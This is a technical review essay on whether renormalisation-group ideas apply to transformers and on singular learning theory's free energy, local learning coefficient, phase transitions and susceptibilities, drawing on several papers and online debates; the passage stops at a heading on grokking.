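A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things:

1. **Attention.** The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each position. Position i gives position j a weight proportional to e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the query. The weights add up to 1, and the layer adds the weighted average of the values to the numbers at position i. Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel.
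2. **Feedforward step.** A small network processes each position separately and adds its result to the same numbers.

All tokens interact in the attention step and none in the feedforward step, as *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes. *From Embeddings to Dyson Series* (2026) puts this in terms of lattice physics, with attention as a nonlocal coupling between sites and the feedforward step acting on each site separately.

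The formula for attention weights does not include the distance between tokens i and j. Most models add information about position, so a head can learn to give nearby tokens more weight, but it doesn't have to. In a model that writes text from left to right, each token can draw on any earlier token within a single layer. Convolutions three positions wide would need 1,000 layers to connect two tokens 1,000 places apart.

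Depth is also a poor measure of scale. In a transformer, the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer add their results to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. Layer 30 can therefore use something that layer 1 added, provided no layer in between has cancelled it. When RG removes a spin, by contrast, that spin affects later steps only through the new couplings. A transformer also doesn't reduce the number of variables. If 1,000 tokens go in, every layer outputs 1,000 lists of numbers, and the lists are the same length at every layer.

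A third option is to count two tokens as close if one attends strongly to the other. Attention is then local almost by definition. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) takes this approach within a general theory of layered systems. It treats each update of the residual stream as diffusion on a graph of tokens, with depth as the scale, so strongly linked tokens merge into blocks. But attention weights change with the input, the layer and the head, and one token can attend to another that doesn't attend to it. Many heads also give most of their weight to a "sink", often the first token, when nothing in the context is relevant to them. If strong attention meant closeness, every token would be one step from the sink and at most two steps from every other token.

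| Distance | What RG would need | What a transformer does |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | Influence that fades with distance | Connects any two positions in one layer |
| Depth | Later steps that see only the coarse result | Carries early results forward in the residual stream |
| Similarity of representations | One stable, symmetric measure | Uses a different, one-way measure in each head |

### How far attention reaches in practice

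An architecture that allows long-range interaction might still learn to be mostly local. Recent measurements show that transformers do so only in part.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that attention in GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT models falls steeply up to a distance of about 40 to 50 tokens and then levels off. At 80 tokens the average weight was 0.001 to 0.002. These weights are small, but a hundred distant tokens at 0.0015 each would together receive 15% of the total attention. In a magnet with short-range couplings, by contrast, the influence of distant spins would keep falling towards zero.

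*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a census of all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, using windows of 2,048 tokens. Sinks received 60% of the attention. Of the rest, 8.1% went to the previous token and about 36% to tokens at least 65 places back, split almost evenly between content words and function words. Nearly half of the heads mainly read distant content.

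Attention is more local in other models. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes a transformer in which each head reads only the most recent position whose key matches exactly, so its range is easy to measure. Most of the 576 heads read from short distances, and the later layers have more long-range heads. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) found that all but one of the heads in one late layer linked tokens less than 50 places apart on average. The remaining head matched identical tokens across the whole text.

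A few long-range heads may matter disproportionately. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their average distance and found that disabling the longest-range quarter hurt accuracy much more than disabling the shortest-range quarter. The gap widened when the evidence was further from the masked token. Similarly, in physics, the ordinary Ising chain has no phase transition but gains one if even a small fixed fraction of its spins have random long-range links.

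The same study is somewhat encouraging for the RG program, because the ranking of heads by range hardly changed from text to text, with a mean correlation of 0.94 over 700 samples. A head's range is therefore fairly stable, and researchers could use it to sort heads by scale even though no layer has a scale of its own.

### Architectures with scales built in

Convolutional image networks with pooling are much closer to the block spins of RG. After a convolution three pixels wide and 2 × 2 pooling, each value depends on a 4 × 4 patch of the image. A second such stage extends the patch to 10 × 10 and a third to 22 × 22, and each stage reduces the number of positions by a factor of four. Distance on the image remains meaningful at every stage because each one combines only neighbouring values.

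Wavelet models separate the scales without discarding anything. The simplest version replaces each pair of numbers with their average and half their difference, so 5 and 3 become 4 and 1. It stores the differences as the finest detail and repeats the procedure on the averages. Every stored number then has both a position and a scale. A wavelet model of images learns how the details at each scale depend on the coarser picture. These dependencies can be local even when distant pixels are correlated, because the coarser picture already contains most of the long-range correlation. The NeuralRG network of Li and Wang is similar but uses learned transformations instead of fixed averages.

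In diffusion models, the noise level acts as the scale. This works for photographs because their coarse patterns are much stronger than their fine ones. The variance of a pattern falls roughly as 1/k², where k is the number of waves that fit across the image, while the added noise has the same variance at every k. Noise of standard deviation σ therefore hides patterns with k above a limit proportional to 1/σ, so doubling σ doubles the width of the finest visible detail.

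The link between noise and scale depends on the data as well as the model. A language model that masks random tokens may hide either an adjective or the main verb, so the fraction of masked tokens does not correspond to a length in the same way. A diffusion model's architecture can also be nonlocal. The diffusion transformer, which Greenspan and colleagues cite as a promising case, removes noise using attention, which mixes positions freely within each step. Only the sequence of steps is ordered by scale.

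### What physicists do with long-range interactions

The roadmap team accepted that a theory of attention would be nonlocal in the input tokens, and argued that much depends on how one measures locality. Their position has support from physics, where RG can handle some long-range interactions and other systems can be solved without it.

Suppose that every pair of spins in a chain interacts, with a coupling J/r^α at distance r. A break between two ordered halves now affects every pair that straddles it, about r pairs at each distance r. If α is 3, the total penalty stays finite as the chain grows, so a long enough chain loses its order, as the ordinary Ising chain does. If α is 1.5, the penalty grows with the length. In a chain of a million spins, a break in the middle multiplies the weight by about e^(−3,300J), while the million possible positions contribute a factor of only e^14. Order therefore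 survives at large J, and the chain has a phase transition.

RG can describe this transition because a power law keeps its form when the unit of length changes. If the unit doubles, every coupling changes by the same factor, 2^(−α). Physicists track the interaction's overall strength instead of cutting it off at some range. On a square lattice, the standard theory predicts that the critical exponents vary with α when α is between 3 and 3.75, and that above 3.75 they are those of the nearest-neighbour magnet. Long-range dependence therefore changes the kind of RG here in a predictable way.

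At the other extreme, every pair of N spins has the same coupling, J/N. Distance then has no meaning. The energy depends only on the average spin m, and the state with the largest total weight satisfies

m = tanh(Jm).

For J below 1, the only solution is m = 0. At J = 1.1, there are also solutions near +0.50 and −0.50, and the magnet is ordered. This is mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of all the other spins with their average. It becomes exact as N grows. It goes from individual spins to the whole magnet without any scales in between.

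A similar calculation applies to attention. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which attention scores are multiplied by γ ln n, where n is the number of tokens. Suppose that each token has a score of 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other token. Each token then gives itself n^(γ/2) times the weight it gives any other token, but there are n − 1 other tokens. Below γ = 2, the other tokens together receive most of the attention, and above it the token attends almost entirely to itself. For 1,000 tokens, the share of attention a token gives itself is 3% at γ = 1 and 97% at γ = 3. For a million tokens, the shares are 0.1% and 99.9%. The change is sharper in longer contexts, as expected of a phase transition. When the scores vary more, there is also a middle phase in which a few highly relevant tokens receive most of the attention.

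These results show that a physical theory is possible without locality. But the solvable cases have very regular couplings. If the couplings in the all-to-all magnet have random signs, mean-field theory still works, but the solution has a huge number of competing states. The couplings in a trained transformer are neither equal nor random, and they change with every input. Mean-field theory also doesn't provide what researchers in the interpretability program most want from RG, a series of descriptions between single components and the whole.

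### Boltzmann machines and long-range spins

De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Short sighted deep learning*, tested whether the resemblance between Boltzmann machines and RG holds in a long-range magnet. They repeated earlier experiments, which had used nearest-neighbour spins, on a square lattice with couplings that fall off with distance as 1/r³. Their simulations gave a critical temperature of about 7.7 and scaling dimensions of 0.53 for the spin and 1 for the local energy. The standard theory of long-range magnets gives 0.5 and 1 for these dimensions, so physicists understand this system well.

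They first ran a single machine in a loop, with 100 visible and 81 hidden units:

| Starting temperature | Spin dimension (target 0.53) | Energy dimension (target 1) | Final temperature (target 7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.25 | about 6 |
| 7.7 | near 0 | about 1.2 | 3.75 |
| 14 | negative | no stable value | stayed high |

A negative dimension would mean that correlations grow with distance, which is impossible in this magnet. With nearest-neighbour spins, the loop had settled near the critical temperature and roughly reproduced the spin dimension, but here the result depended on the starting point and was wrong in every case.

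They then compared a stack of three machines with ordinary block averaging. Block averaging again gave compact patches of correlation that grew at each step, but this time the stack's patches were scattered and did not grow from layer to layer. The measured temperature rose with each block-averaging step, from 6.25 to 7 and then 7.5, but fell through the stack, from about 12.5 to just above 7.5.

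The temperatures are the weakest part of the evidence, and the missing patches are harder to dismiss. A second network estimated the temperatures, and its estimate for the first block-averaged lattices was well below the original samples' 7.7, even though block averaging should leave a critical magnet at its critical temperature. The loop also used only a tenth as many training samples per temperature as the earlier experiment.

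De Mello Koch and colleagues suggest that the machine has to learn from the data which spins are neighbours, and that this is harder when distant spins are also correlated. They also suggest that its energy function may be too simple to determine correlations between pairs of spins. The second explanation is doubtful, because summing over the hidden units creates couplings between visible ones. Whatever the cause, block averaging worked on the long-range magnet and the trained network did not. The roadmap team's reply is therefore right about the physics, but this network did not learn the kind of RG that the magnet required.

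### Attention as a relevant coupling

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, tried a similar test on small transformers. Their data were random sequences of 16 symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before, with correlations fading over either 1.2 or 6.7 steps. They trained six-layer networks, with and without attention, to fill in hidden symbols, and asked whether attention acts like a relevant coupling, one whose effect grows from layer to layer.

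With short correlations, both networks did about as well as a predictor that uses only symbol frequencies. With long correlations, the network without attention stayed at that level, while the transformer improved on it by 0.195 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Without attention, the effective rank of the representations, roughly the number of independent directions they use, fell from 12.7 to 1.8. With attention, it rose from 12.9 to about 25 in the first layer and stayed near there. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that attention is irrelevant for data with short correlations and relevant for data with long correlations.

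The measurements are clear, but they can be explained without RG. A network without attention processes each position alone, so it has no information about a hidden symbol, and attention can help only if the other symbols are informative. Their transformer also receives no positional information, so it can use which symbols occur in a sequence but not their order. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of distance between tokens. Their formula for the effect of attention assumes a small change, and they acknowledge that it breaks down in the long-correlation case, where attention matters most.

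### Distance along a tree

Text may be local if distance is measured by grammar instead of word position. In "The keys that the guard had left on the table were missing", the words "keys" and "were" are nine places apart but directly related in the grammar. Linguists represent such relations as a tree, and coarse-graining could proceed up the tree instead of along the sequence of words.

The random hierarchy model, one of several artificial data models that Greenspan and colleagues review, makes this idea precise. It starts from a single symbol and replaces it with a short string of symbols, chosen at random from that symbol's fixed set. It then does the same to each new symbol, for a fixed number of levels. No two symbols share an allowed string, so a symbol can always be recovered from the string that replaced it. Replacing each string with its parent symbol is therefore an exact coarse-graining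 step. It discards the choice among equivalent strings, which is much like a choice between synonyms.

Trees also produce power laws. Suppose each symbol branches into two, and the correlation between two tokens halves with each level up to their common ancestor. Tokens whose common ancestor is ℓ levels up are typically about 2^ℓ places apart, so the correlation falls as 1/r, where r is the distance between them. At 64 places it is still 1.6% of its starting value, while in a sequence like Haggi-Mani and Rish's, with a correlation length of 6.7, it would be below 0.01%. Lin and Tegmark found that correlations in natural text also fall roughly as a power of distance, and proposed hidden trees as the reason.

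The amount of training data limits how far up the tree a network can learn. With P examples, the random error in a measured correlation is about 1/√P, so a correlation that falls as 1/r is detectable only up to a distance of about √P. Ten thousand examples would reveal structure over about 100 tokens, and a million would reveal it over about 1,000. Greenspan and colleagues summarise research on the random hierarchy model that finds an effective context window of this kind and uses it to derive a scaling law for the loss. This window is a good candidate for the network's implicit cutoff.

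The same model predicts that if one adds noise to an image and a diffusion model then removes it, the original class, such as "dog", will not survive above a critical noise level. Researchers confirmed this on real data. This is one of the better cases for RG because it combines a hierarchy in the data with a scale in the architecture.

Natural language is harder to coarse-grain because its trees are irregular. In the random hierarchy model, the symbols to be grouped always occupy the same positions, so a fixed rule can find them, whereas finding the groups in a real sentence requires parsing it first. A coarse-graining rule for a language model would therefore have to depend on the input, as attention does, and could then be as complicated as the computation it was meant to simplify.

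### Does depth run from fine to coarse?

Even people who accept depth as a scale disagree about its direction. Greenspan's roadmap described learning as a flow from a coarse description to a finer one, because the network adds structure. A reader objected that this was backwards, because a classifier starts with a detailed image, ends with a label and generalises by discarding irrelevant detail. Greenspan replied that training goes from coarse to fine, but that one can describe an input's passage through the layers as either removing detail or refining features.

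The literature is also inconsistent about what the coarse end is. Greenspan and colleagues point out that two lines of work use opposite conventions. One, which they review, treats Bayesian learning as RG in reverse, because each new observation distinguishes between theories that previously looked the same, so the coarse end is a random network that has learned nothing. In the other, the wide-network theory of Howard and colleagues, the coarse end consists of the modes that the network can learn.

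Part of this is only a matter of labels, since training and processing an input are different processes and need not run the same way. But which way the processing runs through the layers should be measurable. Haggi-Mani and Rish's network without attention used fewer directions with depth, as coarse-graining would suggest, while their transformer used about twice as many after the first layer as before it. Language models add another difficulty because they output a probability for each possible next token. Their middle layers may well represent coarse properties such as the topic, but their last layers have to turn these back into a choice between particular words, so a single network may run both ways.

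## Singular learning theory and its phase transitions

In singular learning theory (SLT), a phase transition occurs when the Bayesian posterior switches from one region of parameter settings to another as examples accumulate. The theory does not need a notion of scale or distance. Watanabe proved the formula behind these transitions in the limit of unlimited data, and researchers disagree about how accurate it is for networks of realistic size.

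### Why networks are singular

A straight-line model has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and changing either gives a different line. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on those predictions. They call all other models singular.

Neural networks are singular for several reasons. Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, and so does swapping two hidden units in the same layer. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. Only solutions that leave a unit unused have this last freedom, so the weights can vary much more around some solutions than around others without changing the output.

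Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure this room. They take a trained solution and consider the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the volume usually shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If the loss is w², the settings within ε are those between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom and λ is ¼. In a regular model with d parameters λ is always d/2, but in a singular model it can be much smaller.

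Lau and colleagues compare two two-parameter losses. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and making the loss tolerance 100 times stricter leaves 1% of the area that met the original tolerance. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and the same change leaves about 32%. A solution with a low λ is simple in that its parameters need little precision. Halving an already small error takes about λ extra bits to specify them.

### The free energy of a region

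The Bayesian posterior weights each parameter setting w by e^(−nL(w)) times a prior, where n is the number of examples and L(w) is the average loss per example. The prior expresses how plausible each setting was before any data arrived. n acts like an inverse temperature, since increasing it lowers the weight of high-loss settings relative to low-loss ones.

The total weight of a region comes almost entirely from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best. That weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL), where L is now the lowest loss in the region, multiplied by the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

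F = nL + λ log n.

The logarithm is natural, and the formula omits smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior. The two terms compete, much as the penalty for a break in the Ising chain competes with the number of places to put it. The fit term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only as log n, so a simple region can be favored when data are scarce and a more accurate one can replace it as n grows.

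Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and region B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 15. Their free energies are equal when 0.02n = 10 log n, which happens near n = 4,170:

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 441.5 | 444.4 | about 20:1 for A |
| 4,170 | 458.7 | 458.6 | about even |
| 4,340 | 475.9 | 472.8 | about 20:1 for B |

The favoured region's loss falls from 0.10 to 0.08 as the posterior switches, so this resembles a first-order transition. The posterior odds go from 20:1 for one region to 20:1 for the other within about 4% of the balance point on either side.

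The difference in λ is analogous to system size. If B had λ = 105 instead of 15, the balance point would move to about 54,500 examples, and the same change in odds would occur within 0.3% of it. The LLC can't exceed half the number of parameters, so only a large network can have a very sharp transition of this kind.

The formula does not include training steps. A network trained on a fixed set of 4,170 examples has a single posterior, which stays the same however long gradient descent runs.

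### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander around a trained solution and measure how much the loss rises:

1. Start at the trained solution.
2. Take many small steps, each combining the gradient of the loss on a random batch, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point.
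3. Wait until the loss stops rising, then average it over the remaining steps.
4. Subtract the loss at the starting point and multiply the difference by n/log n.

For instance, with 100,000 examples and an average loss increase of 0.01, the estimate is 87. The method works because the noise acts as heat, and the LLC is the corresponding heat capacity. A direction in which the loss is quadratic absorbs a fixed amount of thermal energy and adds ½ to the estimate, a quartic direction adds ¼, and a flat direction adds nothing.

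Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. Miki Aoyagi had already derived exact learning coefficients for these networks, and the estimates agreed well with her values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even among networks whose training loss had fallen to zero. No exact value is available for ResNet18, so its estimates are useful mainly for comparing similar runs.

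Several things can bias an estimate:

| Problem | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steps too small, or too few of them | The parameters don't spread out, so the estimate is too low |
| Steps too large | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make it diverge |
| The parameters escape to a region of lower loss | The estimate is too low and can be negative |
| Pull towards the starting point too strong | The estimate reflects the pull more than the loss |

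The best step size also varies with network size. Experiments by Lau and colleagues suggest that the pull leaves the exponent unchanged, but they have not proved it. The result can depend on the size of the neighbourhood too. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening the neighbourhood can't raise the coefficient, because a region's coefficient is the lowest of those at the points inside it.

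### Polygons in a toy model

The best test of the free energy formula is on a network small enough for exact calculation. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used a model that Anthropic researchers introduced to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.

Each input is a list of six numbers. One of them, chosen at random, lies between 0 and 1, and the others are zero. The network compresses the list into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. It has 12 weights and 6 biases. The weights form six arrows in a plane, one for each input feature, and training spreads the arrows out so that the features interfere less.

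Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth feature. The hexagon represents all six features.

| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth feature | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

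For these solutions, λ is half the number of directions in parameter space in which the loss rises. The hexagon has 17 such directions out of 18, because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so its λ is 8.5. The ordinary pentagon has three more directions in which the loss doesn't change, those of the unused arrow and its bias, so its λ is 7.

The hexagon fits better but the pentagon is simpler, so SLT predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should happen at n = 601 examples. They drew samples from the posterior at many values of n, using ten datasets for each, and sorted the samples by their number of corners. The switch appeared between 600 and 700 examples.

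This is a success, with two qualifications. First, the prediction of 601 includes a constant for the prior, which favours short arrows and so makes the hexagon less likely. The two-term formula alone gives about 445. Second, the change is gradual because the two values of λ differ by only 1.5. According to the formula, the odds go from 20:1 in favour of the pentagon at about 430 examples to 20:1 in favour of the hexagon at about 765. The experiment confirms that the posterior shifts where the theory predicts, but a gradual change in an 18-parameter model is weak evidence for sharp transitions in large models.

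The LLC is also hard to estimate in this model. With the same sampling settings for every solution, some estimates were negative. After Chen and colleagues tuned the step size for each group of solutions, their estimates for the three in the table averaged 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0, with standard deviations of 0.9, 1.3 and 0.6. The last two averages exceed 9, the highest value possible with 18 parameters.

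### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Chen and colleagues also trained the toy model by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. They started it near high-loss solutions with four corners so that they could observe transitions. In about a quarter of the runs from 30 random seeds, the loss stayed on a plateau, then dropped suddenly to a new one. Each plateau matched a known critical point. In one typical run, the network went from one kind of square to another and then to a pentagon. The estimated LLC rose at each drop in the loss. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, had plateaus at the same levels.

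The posterior and gradient descent therefore pass through the same kinds of solution, and both move from simple, inaccurate solutions towards complex, accurate ones. But their transitions differ. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from pentagon to hexagon, although this is the clearest transition in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the free energy formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, yet none of the training sequences they list ends at the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier.

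To connect the two kinds of transition, they propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two solutions at some number of examples n. A posterior transition need not have a matching training transition, so the missing switch to the hexagon doesn't refute the hypothesis. Most of the training transitions they saw fit it. Two are unclear because the predicted posterior transition occurs at such small n that the neglected terms matter.

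The hypothesis is weaker than it may seem. If the loss falls and the constant terms are ignored, a Bayesian transition exists exactly when λ rises, so the hypothesis amounts to the claim that complexity rises when training lowers the loss. That regularity is useful, and it could turn out to be false in other networks, but it doesn't give the training step at which a transition happens. The formula puts one of the observed transitions, from a square to the pentagon, at about 380 examples, but gradient descent had 1,000 from the start.

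Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to connect the theory to training time using the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on an energy barrier. Lakkapragada proposed that the time between two transitions in training depends exponentially on the change in free energy, and tested this on 60 copies of the toy model. The fitted line sloped in the opposite direction to the prediction. A cruder method of detecting transitions gave a slope in the predicted direction, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

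Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, which the states' free energies don't determine. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barriers in a network as future work. Until someone does so, SLT can help predict which states a network favours, but not how fast it moves between them.

SLT researchers generally accept the distinction between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Lau and colleagues say that the LLC's role in determining what a model tends to learn "is only rigorously established for Bayesian learning", though they suspect it extends to gradient descent. Dmitry Vaintrob, who helped develop the RG roadmap, argued in the comments on Joar Skalse's 2023 post *my criticism of singular learning theory* that the difference matters more than many people realise. A network trained on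 modular addition sometimes memorises its examples even though a general solution exists, and Vaintrob thinks this makes no sense unless gradient descent and Bayesian learning are very different.

### Is the formula accurate at realistic sizes?

The formula becomes exact when the network stays fixed and the number of examples goes to infinity, but practitioners increase network size and the number of examples together. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theorem but argues that the formula may become accurate only when the number of examples is exponentially large in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob calls the claim that SLT is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

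Vaintrob's other main argument is that singularities are fragile. Suppose a simplified account of a network gives the loss as w⁴, but the true loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². The quadratic term, however small, dominates close enough to zero, so the exact λ is ½ instead of ¼. Almost any imperfection in the simplified account has this effect. The theorem then gives the same λ as for a regular model, apart from corrections for exact symmetries of the architecture.

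This example also suggests a reply, because the quadratic term begins to matter only at about a million examples. With fewer, the posterior behaves as if λ were ¼, so the approximate singularity is the more useful guide. Vaintrob had made a similar point in the comments on Skalse's post, where he expected realistic networks to have enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. But the theorem no longer guarantees the answer, so researchers have to check in each case whether the approximation holds.

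A polynomial of degree d is a regular model, so its λ should be about d/2. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degrees up to 1,000, with inputs restricted to intervals such as −0.5 to 0.5. The estimates of λ were all below d/2, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. Lakkapragada argues that restricting the inputs creates singularities, because different polynomials can agree on a short interval. That can't be right, since two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points.

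A more likely explanation is that some coefficients barely affect the loss. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the twentieth power of x is never larger than one millionth, so changing its coefficient by 1 has almost no effect on the loss. Each polynomial also had only 500 training examples, so above degree 499 there are more coefficients than examples, and some combinations of coefficients don't affect the training loss. Coefficients with little or no influence on the loss affect the estimate in the same way as a true singularity.

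Two other tests turned out better. For a linear network that passes 100 inputs through a layer of r units, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada's fitted curve, 87.3r − 0.43r², had the right shape but was about 13% too low. For nonlinear autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it, the estimate rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of independent directions in the data, a relationship no theory had predicted.

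The deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues are stronger evidence against Vaintrob's worry about size. The largest had around 100 million parameters and only a million examples, yet the estimates were close to the theoretical values. But the data came from a linear network of the same shape, and Lau and colleagues had reduced the rank of many of its matrices by making some singular values exactly zero. (The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions.) Vaintrob expects SLT to work in this case, where the singularity is exact and has a clear gap around it.

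Weight matrices in trained networks usually have no such gap. Vaintrob describes the bulk of their singular values as falling roughly as i^(−α), where i is the value's position from largest to smallest and α is between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 101st value is only 0.4% smaller than the 100th. To apply SLT to approximating such a matrix by a product of two smaller ones, one has to treat the values beyond some cutoff as zero and the rest as large. Vaintrob reports that the resulting prediction fails badly at every number of examples and has the wrong power law. Wide-network theory has the same difficulty with power-law spectra.

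The post's other counterexample is a theory of modular addition in which every neuron draws its weights from the same distribution. The free energy is then roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and no one singular point determines it. The coefficient that corresponds to λ is irrational, whereas SLT requires λ to be rational.

Vaintrob does not conclude that SLT researchers' experiments are wrong. Free energy, heat capacity and the response to small disturbances are meaningful for any system with a Boltzmann distribution, whether or not singularities control it. He would describe the experiments as thermodynamics applied to machine learning, with SLT and mean-field theory as two theories of the results. This reading seems right for most of the evidence. A measured rise in the LLC shows that the solution has become more sensitive to disturbance, but not that the network has moved from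 one singularity to another.

### What the theory says about generalisation

Early accounts of SLT presented it as an explanation of why neural networks generalise. Skalse objected that SLT measures how easily a particular model can represent a function, which need not match how simple or plausible the function is. His example was a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials, built so that x² counts as simpler than the constant function 0 by SLT's measure.

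Lau and colleagues accept the point and give an even plainer example. Their model has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a table of random values. At w = 1 the model is f₁, with λ = ½, and at w = 0 it is f₂, with λ = 1/16. The random table therefore counts as much the simpler of the two. If the typical difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, a tenth of the range of w gives the random table with a squared error below 10⁻¹⁶, but only about a billionth of the range gives f₁ that accurately.

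A preference for low λ can explain a preference for simple functions only if simple functions have low λ in neural networks. Lau and colleagues find this plausible, since a network's parameters act more like the code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they leave it as an open problem. The LLC is also a poor basis for comparing different architectures. On one task, Lakkapragada found a lower LLC for a wide network that memorised its data than for a compact model that generalised.

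Murfet answered Skalse by separating two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, which puzzles people who equate complexity with the number of parameters. Murfet thinks that SLT comes close to answering this, subject to the doubts about finite data and gradient descent. In Bayesian learning, the average error on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

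where L₀ is roughly the best achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another property of the model and data. If λ and ν are small, the error can be low however many parameters there are.

The other question is why neural networks, in particular, do well on the kinds of data people care about. Murfet agreed that SLT is far from answering it. The formula reduces the question to why λ and ν are small for such networks and data, which Murfet considers real progress. Skalse found the reduction relevant but thought it more promising to study directly which functions a network's parameters tend to produce.

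Murfet and Skalse ended close to agreement. Murfet conceded that introductory posts had led some readers to think SLT had solved the second question, and said its value lies in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested setting out the gap in a table of what people want and what SLT currently provides. He also argued that Skalse's preferred approach is itself part of the theory of singular models.

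Safety researchers therefore cannot take a low LLC as a sign of good behaviour. They can use the free energy formula to compare an honest solution with a deceptive one only if they have already identified both and measured the loss and LLC of each.

### From transitions to susceptibilities

Since 2025, Timaeus, the research organisation behind much of the work on SLT and AI safety, has focused more on measurements that don't require a phase transition. The main one is the susceptibility, a term from physics for how much a system responds to a small push, such as a magnet's response to a weak external field.

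For a network, the push is a small change in the training data, such as a little more computer code. Suppose that the change adds hΔL to the loss, where h is its size. Choose some quantity φ that depends on the parameters, for example the loss when only one part of the network is free to vary. In the posterior, the average of φ then changes at the rate

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −n Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance on the right measures how φ and ΔL vary together as the parameters fluctuate under the original data. A researcher can therefore predict the effect of new data from fluctuations around the existing solution, without retraining. If the loss is quadratic, a parameter that the original data constrain ten times less firmly moves ten times as far.

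Garrett Baker and co-authors at Timaeus used susceptibilities to study how the parts of a small language model respond to shifts in its training data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* praises this work and notes that it doesn't assume that singularities control the posterior. The work also fits the aim Hoogland described of relating training data to the structures inside a model. The same kind of sampling can track the LLC over a training run, and researchers have used this to divide transformer training into stages.

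Susceptibilities can be used to predict how a change in the data would affect a model's internal structure. In 2026, researchers at Timaeus proposed using them in reverse, by choosing a desired change in structure and solving for the data that would produce it. They called this "patterning" and reported that reweighting the data of a small language model could speed up or delay the formation of a known circuit.

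Patterning is an inverse problem, so it can lose precision in the same way as reversing coarse-graining. If one combination of internal quantities responds 100 times more weakly to changes in the data than another, solving for the data magnifies errors in its measurement 100 times more. Some desired changes may also be impossible because no available data affect the relevant quantities. Unlike someone trying to reverse coarse-graining, a researcher can test the solution by training a model on the proposed data and checking whether the structure changes as intended.

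Susceptibilities share the weaknesses of LLC estimation. They describe the posterior, not gradient descent, and they depend on how well the sampled parameters explore the neighbourhood of a solution. Their predictions also hold only for small changes. In the example of regions A and B, at the balance point of 4,170 examples, a change in the data that raises A's loss by 0.001 multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 65. Sampling that stays near the solution in A does not detect this, because it never reaches B. Susceptibilities can therefore measure gradual changes without a phase transition, but they can miss an approaching jump to a distant solution.

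## Grokking as a test case

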